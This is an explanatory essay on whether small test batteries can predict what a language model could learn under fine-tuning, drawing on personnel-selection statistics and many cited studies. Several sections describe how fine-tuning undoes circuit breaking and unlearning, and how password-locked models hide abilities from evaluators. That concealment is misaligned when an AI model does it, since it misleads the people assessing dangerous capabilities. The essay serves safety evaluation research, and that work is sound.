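# Can a small set of tests predict what an AI model could learn under fine-tuning?

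## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Their developers test each new model before release, and some of the tests cover dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests measure the model as it is when tested. Others may later train it further (fine-tuning) or build software around it, and either step can raise its scores. Personnel psychologists have studied a similar problem for about a century. An employer gives applicants a short set of tests, hires and trains some of the applicants, and wants to know how accurately the tests predicted who would do the work well. The psychologists' methods also apply, though imperfectly, to the question of whether a small set of tests can predict what a model could learn.

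### Two models with similar scores

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). For some models, they first removed documents about dual-use biology from the training text. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents. They trained another model on the unfiltered text and applied circuit breaking to copies of it. Circuit breaking is a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on an unwanted topic. They then tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats.

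The two treatments lowered scores by about the same amount. Circuit breaking lowered them slightly more when the model could see the four options, and filtering lowered them slightly more when it could not. Then the team fine-tuned the models on the same 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text (a token is a word or a piece of one), which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The circuit-broken models regained the knowledge, but the filtered models mostly did not acquire it over some 10,000 training steps. Even fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo filtering. The later paper *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies with similar results, in which undoing a data filter took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute. The likely reason is that circuit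 breaking hid knowledge the model still had, so fine-tuning only needed to elicit it, whereas fine-tuning had to teach the filtered models something they had never learned.

The direct score, meaning the score of a model as it stands, could not have told the two kinds apart before fine-tuning. Harder versions of the same test gave contradictory results. When the team put 16 sample questions with their answers into the prompt, the filtered models scored higher than the circuit-broken ones, the opposite of their order after fine-tuning. An automated search for strings of text that draw out correct answers gave the filtered models the lower average score, which matched the order after fine-tuning. Anyone who knew how each model had been made could have guessed the outcome without a test, but outsiders rarely know that much about a commercial model.

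*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, after various attempts to remove hazardous knowledge. A measure of how much the removal had changed the model's internal workings on the target topic correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy that retraining later restored. Accuracy before retraining did not indicate how much would be restored. But 11 cases are very few, and in some of them the removal had barely changed the model. Those versions had little to regain, so they strengthen the correlation but do little to test whether the measure predicts recovery.

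### How developers build models and how others change them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a text model usually learns to predict the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well reply to a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually train it on requests paired with good replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

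Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, such as exam questions with their solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying supplied solutions. A person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning covers both methods, since both change the model's weights. Scaffolding is software around the model, such as search tools, a memory or a loop that lets it try again, and does not change the weights.

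Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. When a developer has published a model's weights, far more people can therefore alter the model than could have made it. The concern here is that a model may do badly in a test and much better after fine-tuning. This is the reverse of what the report calls an "evaluation gap", where systems do well in tests and worse in the real world.

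### Correlation, rank agreement and perplexity

A correlation coefficient, r, summarises how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate it, we express each model's two scores as distances from their averages in standard deviations, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all the models. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when models far above average on one score are as far above average on the other, and near 0 when the scores have no straight-line relation.

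Often only the order matters. Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both scores put the pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. If a test orders eight of them the same way as the later outcome and reverses two, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. *LogME* (2021), a paper on choosing pretrained models, converts tau into the probability that the test orders a given pair correctly, which is (tau + 1)/2, or 80% here. A test with a tau of zero is therefore no better than chance. Research on choosing a model to fine-tune now usually uses a weighted version of tau, according to *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), because users care mainly about the order at the top of the list.

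Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a stretch of text. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Evaluators can compute perplexity for any base model on any text without writing test questions, which makes it a tempting predictor.

### The selection problem

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a hiring practice that begins with a job analysis, which establishes what the work requires and which outcome the tests should predict. That outcome is called the criterion. The employer then gives applicants a battery of tests, hires and trains some of them, and later measures the criterion. The correlation between a test's scores and the criterion is that test's validity coefficient.

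Psychologists call this a predictive study, and it is slow. A concurrent study is quicker because the researcher tests current employees and compares their scores with how well they already perform. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 80% of the studies in the field's meta-analyses are concurrent. There is therefore much less evidence about people who took a test before learning the job than the number of studies suggests.

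The coefficients are modest. Sackett and colleagues estimate 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.31 for general cognitive ability tests, all against overall job performance. According to SIOP, the professional society of industrial psychologists, the last figure contradicted the field's half-century-old belief that cognitive ability is the best predictor. These figures are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, it should be below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten.

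The scheme maps onto language models piece by piece:

| Personnel selection | Language models |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Model before any further training |
| Battery of tests | Small fixed set of tests |
| Test score | Direct score |
| Training course | Fine-tuning run |
| Later performance (the criterion) | Fine-tuned score: the same model's score after training for the task |
| Validity coefficient | Correlation, across models, between a predictor and the fine-tuned score |

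AI researchers already use some of these terms. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on model benchmarks (standard public tests), lists predictive validity as one property by which to judge a benchmark. Predictive validity is how well a test predicts future performance.

Job-knowledge tests and work samples are among the better predictors of job performance, but Sackett and colleagues point out that they do not suit entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after hiring. An evaluator faces the same problem when testing a model on dangerous biology if somebody may later train the model in that subject. A low score may mean only that the model has not had that training yet.

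### Where the mapping fails

Some critics object to any borrowing from human testing. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, argues that a test built for people may draw on a different mix of abilities when a model takes it, limiting its predictive validity. That is a good reason not to carry over the human coefficients or assume that a human intelligence test measures intelligence in a model. But it isn't a reason to reject the procedure, because researchers can compute new validity coefficients on models, using tests made for models.

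Researchers can fine-tune identical copies of a model on different data, whereas no job applicant can take two training courses from the same starting point. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the data. The criterion that the tests must predict is therefore a range of possible outcomes, and a study that reports one fine-tuned score has sampled that range only once. Copying also lets researchers fine-tune every model they have tested, including the unpromising ones, while employers never learn how the people they turned away would have done.

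Independent cases are also hard to find. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, but a great many descend from a few ancestors. One IBM base model had 146 derivatives, and related models have more similar published descriptions than random pairs do. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that share the Llama-7B design and sorted them into six unrelated groups.

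Even models with no common ancestor tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This agreement was more likely when the models shared a developer or were both highly accurate.

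This affects how far we can trust a validity coefficient. Suppose a study finds r = 0.7 across 61 models. If the models were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.81. If they came from six families and each family counted only once, it would run from −0.26 to 0.96, which is too wide to be of much use. For any real collection, the width of the correct interval is somewhere between these two, because models in the same family differ in size and training.

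What a model could learn also depends on who trains it. An employer stops training people once they reach a standard, but someone who wants a dangerous skill out of a model can try many data sets and settings and keep the best result. Even luck alone will raise that result. If the scores of separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a test that perfectly predicts the typical run would still underestimate the best one.

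### Ranking, predicting and bounding

Saying that tests "predict" fine-tuning can mean that they rank models by how much they could learn, predict a model's score after fine-tuning, or set an upper limit on that score. Discussions often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An employer testing applicants mostly needs a ranking, because it hires the best of them. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only one model, and needs to know whether fine-tuning could push its abilities past a set limit.

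Ranking means predicting which of two models will do better after the same fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tested how often a measure taken before fine-tuning predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. Predictions from perplexity were right for 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is worse than chance. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between rankings on different benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs in the same order before and 88% after. The higher figures compare fine-tuned rankings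 with each other, so they are not a validity coefficient for tests that a model takes before training.

Predicting a score takes more than a high correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If fine-tuning added 30 points to every model's score, direct and fine-tuned scores would correlate perfectly, but each direct score would be 30 points too low as a forecast. A forecaster has to estimate the gain from models that have already been fine-tuned. The forecast is also imprecise unless the correlation is very high. The errors of the best straight-line forecast have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the criterion. At r = 0.42, the figure for structured interviews, that factor is 0.91, so the errors are only 9% smaller than they would be from guessing the average for everybody. At r = 0.9, the factor is 0.44.

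Bounding the ceiling means finding a level that a model will not pass even with the best methods available. Each fine-tuning run gives a lower limit, since the model reached at least that score. Failed runs, however many, give no upper limit, because the next method may work. For example, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but answered well once the prompt included a passage containing the answer. No model in the study, whatever its defences, withstood fine-tuning and such passages together. An evaluator who took the fine-tuned score for the ceiling would have set it too low. How much danger this adds is open to dispute, since, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can search for the right passage could simply read it.

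## What fine-tuning changes: bringing out an ability or teaching one

Researchers call an ability latent if a model has it but does not use it. Fine-tuning only has to bring out a latent ability, as with the circuit-broken models of O'Brien and colleagues, but it has to teach one the model lacks, as with their filtered models.

### Why direct scores can be the same

Researchers can create latent abilities on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. An evaluator without the password would give the locked model and the weak one about the same score, although only the locked model has the ability.

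This limits how well any battery of direct scores can predict fine-tuning. Suppose two models get the same score on every test in a battery, but the same fine-tuning takes one to 80% and the other to 30%. A forecast based on the battery would be the same for both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 points for one of them. The evaluator would need to add a test on which the two models differ, because no formula for combining the existing scores can tell them apart. Such pairs are probably uncommon among ordinary base models, but they are more likely where a developer has tried to hide or remove an ability, which is also where a wrong forecast could do the most harm.

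### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate elicitation from teaching by how much useful information a model takes from its training data. They start from the model's loss on each label, meaning each correct answer in the data. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that label. It is 1 bit if the probability was one half, and 0.1 bits if it was about 93%. Excess description length (EDL) then takes five steps:

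1. Record the model's loss on the first label, before the model has learned from it.
2. Train the model on that example, move to the next one and do the same, until the model has seen all n examples once.
3. Add up the recorded losses.
4. Finish the training, which may include more passes through the same data, and measure the average loss on new test examples.
5. Subtract n times this final test loss from the sum.

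As a formula:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i before the model trains on it, and L is the final test loss.

The sum is the length of a message. Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Bob already has the original model, the training inputs and the exact training recipe, so Alice only needs to send the labels. She compresses each label using the predictions of the model as trained so far. Bob decodes the label and trains his copy on it, so his model keeps matching hers. The better the model predicts a label, the fewer bits that label takes. Even the finished model would need some bits per label, because its predictions are not perfect. The subtraction removes those bits. The remainder is information that went into the model and helps it with new examples.

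Suppose two models are each fine-tuned on 100 labels, and each model's loss falls from 1 bit to 0.1. One model's loss reaches 0.1 after five labels, while the other's falls evenly over all 100.

| | Drop after 5 labels | Even fall over 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of recorded losses | 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 bits | about 55 bits |
| 100 × final test loss | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| EDL | 4.5 bits | about 45 bits |

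The two models would score the same as each other on tests before training and on tests after it. Only the course of training between those tests shows that one model needed ten times as much information as the other.

Real models differ in a similar way. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models until each matched the loss of a model trained on all the data. One had been through unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge of a topic), and the other had never seen most of the topic because its training data had been filtered. The unlearned model reached that loss within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens on the topic, while the filtered model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

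EDL per example also changes with the size of the training set. In elicitation, the model learns most from the first few examples, so the average falls as the set grows. The average can rise at first in teaching, which Donoway and colleagues illustrate with a task made up of many separate facts, each of which a model learns from one example. After a few examples, most test questions still concern unfamiliar facts, so test loss has hardly fallen. The average then rises until there are about 1.8 examples per fact, and falls after that because most new examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

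A measure of absorbed information should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average, over random draws of training and test data from the same source. The proof assumes what they call population monotonicity, which means that no training step raises the model's loss on the whole population of examples, on average. The model predicts each label before training on it, so its expected loss on that label equals its population loss at that moment. Under population monotonicity, each recorded loss is on average at least as high as the final loss, so the differences add up to at least zero on average.

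Small training steps help to meet the condition, as does stopping before the model overfits, which means memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones. If the condition fails, a negative average means that training has made the model's predictions worse. A single measurement can also dip slightly below zero by chance.

A low value is evidence of elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement, because a model that learned nothing would also have a low value. The format of the answers can also mislead. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which lowers its loss before it gets any better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting only the loss on the answer itself.

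### How little training an ability may need

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) compares full fine-tuning with training only a randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 30% to 70%, for example, closing half the gap would mean a score of 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed across model families, sizes and types of task.

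These counts limit what training can have added. A parameter stored in 32 bits can hold at most 32 bits of information, so 100 of them hold at most 400 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. A broad skill seems unlikely to fit into that, so most of it must already have been in the model. However, needing many parameters does not prove the ability was absent, because randomly chosen parameters may be an inefficient way to reach it.

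*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion to the theoretical paper on EDL, applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

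The controlled experiments are the strongest part of this evidence because the researchers chose what a model knew before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then fine-tuned them on a task that would otherwise have required teaching. The information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and EDL per example followed the pattern of elicitation. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, so the measure does not simply reflect the amount of training. But a skill like multiplication is easy to add or leave out, while a dangerous ability may combine many pieces of knowledge, only some of which a model has.

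In the experiments, how much a small adapter could hold also depended on whether it was eliciting an ability or teaching one. An adapter is a set of extra parameters that people train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for eliciting, and above 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues do not yet have a theory that explains these values.

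### Latent and absent as matters of degree

There is probably no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching one. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest computer program that brings a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

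The last gains required much longer programs. With a program of 100,000 bits, the smaller Olmo3-7B was still far below its best score on these problems, and it needed about 5 million bits to reach it. A model's first gains on a task can therefore look like elicitation and its later ones more like teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled program length at which to separate the two, so they report the whole curve.

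The line between bringing out an ability and teaching one also depends on the user's resources. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense nearly every ability is already there. They therefore count a behaviour as accessible only if the model can produce it within a practical budget for sampling, search and training. If a correct answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, the ability is accessible to someone who can generate and check 100,000 attempts but effectively absent for someone limited to ten.

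Models can also lack an ability to different degrees. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing whole documents raised the loss on medical text as much as cutting training compute roughly 30-fold would have. Removing individual tokens raised it as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which left little room for this difference to appear in the scores, but it was clear from the loss on medical text, without any fine-tuning on medicine.

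Other changes to pretraining can add to the effect of filtering. *DETER* (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed learning about medicine during pretraining. Fine-tuning then needed more than twice as many tokens from medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss as it did after filtering alone.

How much training a model needs to learn a skill depends partly on what else it knows. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a very simple kind of network, fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from pretraining, and that the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of features the task involves. Learning the same task from scratch takes more examples as the number of features grows. Real language models are far more complicated, but the result shows that a network can lack part of a skill and still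 learn it quickly.

Some researchers go much further and credit pretraining with nearly everything. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of a leading commercial system of the time. Its explanation, that the model could already reason and only learned to set its reasoning out, is plausible. It then concludes that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance, because later training cannot elicit an ability the model never acquired. That premise is true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow, because later training can also teach new abilities. The filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering*, for example, caught up after 350 steps.

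### How the training method changes the answer

The same ability can look latent under one training method and absent under another. Donoway and colleagues show this for EDL with two runs on the same model and data, one with a learning rate ten times smaller. The loss falls more slowly in that run, so its losses add up to more, even if both runs reach the same final loss. They treat this as a real difference in efficiency and recommend keeping the method fixed when comparing models. But an attacker can pick whichever method works best, so an evaluator who uses a poor one could overestimate how hard an ability is to bring out.

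In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Across their experiments, supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The paper also lists another team's figure of 88.2% for the same model before training, so some of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers posed or graded the questions.

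Supervised methods also differ from one another. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) presents a method that adjusts expert solutions to be closer to what the model would write itself, then trains the model on them. On chemistry problems, the trained model kept its advantage over the original in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, even at very large k. If training had only made existing good answers more frequent, the original model should have caught up with enough attempts. The method also beat a rival training method by a wide margin once k was above 2. Similar comparisons are central to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

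Even with the same fine-tuning method, the result depends on the model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained for reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss fell. This is a problem for using EDL to predict fine-tuned scores, because EDL is calculated entirely from losses, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score.

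### What evaluators can learn without fine-tuning

Calculating EDL requires fine-tuning, because it uses losses recorded during training. Evaluators can still look for latent abilities with better prompts or repeated sampling. If a short prompt that doesn't give away the answers produces a large gain, the model very probably had the ability already.

Without fine-tuning, evaluators can sometimes show that a model has an ability, but they cannot show that it lacks one. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports tests on models in which researchers had deliberately hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden abilities of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked, so evaluators who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the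 model could not do it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, so a search gives only an upper limit, and somebody may later find a shorter program.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a possible compromise, since evaluators would not have to handle dangerous training material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that unlearned models tend to recover removed content after training on text that does not contain it. The text could not have taught them that content, so they must have kept it in some form. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had seen little of the filtered topic, did not recover it from unrelated text. But if a model recovers nothing, the knowledge may be either missing or just better hidden. To find out how much teaching the model would need,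 evaluators would have to train it on the subject itself, though a brief run might be enough for a forecast.

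## What a small battery measures and how well it predicts fine-tuned scores

An evaluator who does not fine-tune a model has to rely on direct scores, usually from a limited number of tests. A small battery can still capture a lot, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers have measured this overlap closely, but there is much less evidence on whether what the tests have in common also predicts a model's score after fine-tuning. The best evidence comes from a single study of 61 models.

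### Why a few tests can stand for many

Suppose every score in a table of models and tests followed one rule:

score = test's average + test's weight × model's level

Say test A has an average of 50 and a weight of 10, and test B has an average of 30 and a weight of 5. A model that scores 70 on test A must have a level of 2, so it will score 40 on test B. One test would be enough to fill in the model's whole row. Once we subtract each test's average, a table like this has rank one. A rank-two table needs two levels for each model and two weights for each test. Real tables only approximate these patterns, because chance and special strengths also affect scores.

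Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that the table of public benchmark scores is close to rank two. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. They hid some of the scores and estimated them from the rest, describing each model with one number, then two, then more. The estimates were most accurate with two numbers and got worse with more, presumably because the extra numbers fitted noise.

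As a second check, they analyzed parts of the table that had no gaps. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in each part. This evidence is weaker because the complete parts are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

With scores on five benchmarks, their method estimated a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same table and counted the five known scores as errors of zero. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores counted as zero errors here too, which makes the ten-score figure especially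 too low. If a model has 21 public scores and ten are known, the median error is the smallest of the eleven actual prediction errors.

### How to find the common factor

Principal component analysis uses only the scores to find what tests have in common. Researchers usually first put every test on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They then give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The first principal component is the weighted total of a model's scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted total that varies most while having no correlation with any earlier component.

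On this common scale each test has a variance of 1, so the variances of all the components add up to the number of tests. Dividing a component's variance by that number gives its share. With two tests that correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + r)/2. It is 90% when r is 0.8, but it is still 50% when the tests have nothing in common. For k tests that all correlate equally with one another, the formula is

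share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

A large share therefore means more when there are many tests. With 24 uncorrelated tests, the first component's share would be only about 4%.

In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first component, and no group of benchmarks dominates it. This component orders models roughly by overall strength, with the newest large models at the top. The second component, which does not follow strength, separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite an earlier analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which one factor explained 85% of the variance.

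Psychologists found the same pattern in people and called the first factor general intelligence, or g. They have argued ever since about whether g is a real property of the mind or only a summary of correlations. An evaluator can use the first factor for AI models without settling that question, provided it predicts fine-tuned scores. But the factor describes only models like those used to calculate it, so it may not fit a model whose developer filtered a subject out of the training data.

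### How to choose the questions

Just as a few tests can stand for many, a few questions can stand for a whole test. Item response theory, which also underlies graduate admission exams such as the GRE, gives each model an ability, θ, and each question two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around b:

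P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a record of which models answered which questions correctly. The amount that one answer adds to our knowledge of a model's ability is the question's Fisher information:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 gives an information of 1 for a model of ability 0, where P is 0.5. For a model of ability 2, P is 0.98 and the information is only 0.07, because the model was almost certain to get the question right. A question with a discrimination of 0.5 gives only 0.06 even when its difficulty matches the model's ability. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. When difficulty matches ability, a standard error of 0.2 would therefore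 take 25 questions with a discrimination of 2, or 400 with a discrimination of 0.5.

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) applied this to six popular benchmarks totaling 28,632 questions, using answers from more than 5,000 models. They first dropped questions that nearly every model got right and questions unrelated to the overall score. They then drew random subsets of different sizes, kept 350 questions per benchmark, and fitted the model above to those. Finally, they chose the most informative questions across the whole range of ability. The remaining 858 questions, 3% of the original set, reproduced each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and the average over all six with an error of 0.58 points.

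Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The scores reflected three broad traits: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A fixed test of 25 questions per trait gave estimates within about 0.05 standard deviations of those from the full set. These traits concern what a model is willing to do, which may have little bearing on what it could learn.

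For dangerous knowledge, the closest case is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model to these questions, using results from 29 language models. Of the six safety benchmarks studied, WMDP-Bio had the most unequal discrimination, meaning that a small share of its questions provides most of the information that separates one model from another, so it is a good candidate for shortening. With only 29 models, though, the estimates for individual questions are probably rough.

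Careful selection does not always beat a random sample of questions. Kipnis and colleagues' set beat the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. But *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), using data from only 12 models, reports that neither of two selection rules reliably beat random choice at any size. The number of models may explain much of the difference, since 12 answers are too few to estimate a question's discrimination well. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared several selection methods using hundreds of models. Selection helped most in very small sets, and random samples had largely caught up by about 250 questions.

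Very short tests also often fail to show which of two similar models is better. Yauney and colleagues call a comparison reliable if the better model scores higher on the short test at least 80% of the time. No set of ten questions could meet this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters were unreliable.

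All these errors measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one. If the full benchmark predicts fine-tuned scores poorly, a short version that reproduces it perfectly will too. Shortening could even make the prediction worse, because the selection tends to drop questions that almost every model fails. Those questions reveal little about current differences between models, but they may be the kind on which fine-tuning makes the most difference.

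### Two earlier attempts at prediction

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) describes an early attempt to predict fine-tuned scores from a few tests that take little compute. In probing, researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate classifier on its internal activity, for example to tell whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. If the classifier succeeds, the internal activity must contain that information. The researchers ran seven such tests on each of a model's 12 layers and tried to predict its accuracy after fine-tuning on six language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

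Three probing results were enough to predict fine-tuned accuracy with errors about 40% to 80% smaller than those of a baseline that used random numbers instead. Probing took about two hours of computing in total, compared with about 30 hours for the fine-tuning.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the researchers tried every possible trio of results separately for each task, and the best trio was different every time. Seven probes on 12 layers give 84 results and 95,284 trios, so some will fit by luck. The researchers did check each trio by predicting models left out of the calculation, but they also used those checks to choose the winner. Second, their 25 models came from only five originals. The rest were copies that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text, so the probes were partly predicting the amount of damage.

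Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a fixed set of ordinary benchmarks instead. They began with 77 base models from 21 families. The first principal component of the models' scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computing power.

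To predict a harder task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

log(E / (1 − E)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

E is the model's error rate on the harder task, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the S terms are its levels on the first few components. The other numbers are estimated from models whose scores on the task are already known. The curve flattens near 0 and 1, as real scores do when a task is far too easy or too hard for a model.

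This method was used to predict how well models would act as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps rather than answer one question. A curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's score, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. The method was also used to predict the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Here the curve was fitted to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model for its time, and applied to stronger ones.

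This is good evidence that simple tests can predict more than scores on other simple tests. It is also a stricter check than most, because the predicted models were stronger than any used to fit the curve. But agent tasks and chain-of-thought prompting don't change a model's weights, so the predictions only cover what people can get out of a model as it is. Abilities added by fine-tuning could follow a different pattern.

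### Ranking 61 models before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuned scores directly and on a much larger scale. Developers use different training data, so a weaker model may beat a stronger one on a benchmark just because it was trained more on similar questions. To correct for this, the researchers gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, a method they call train-before-test.

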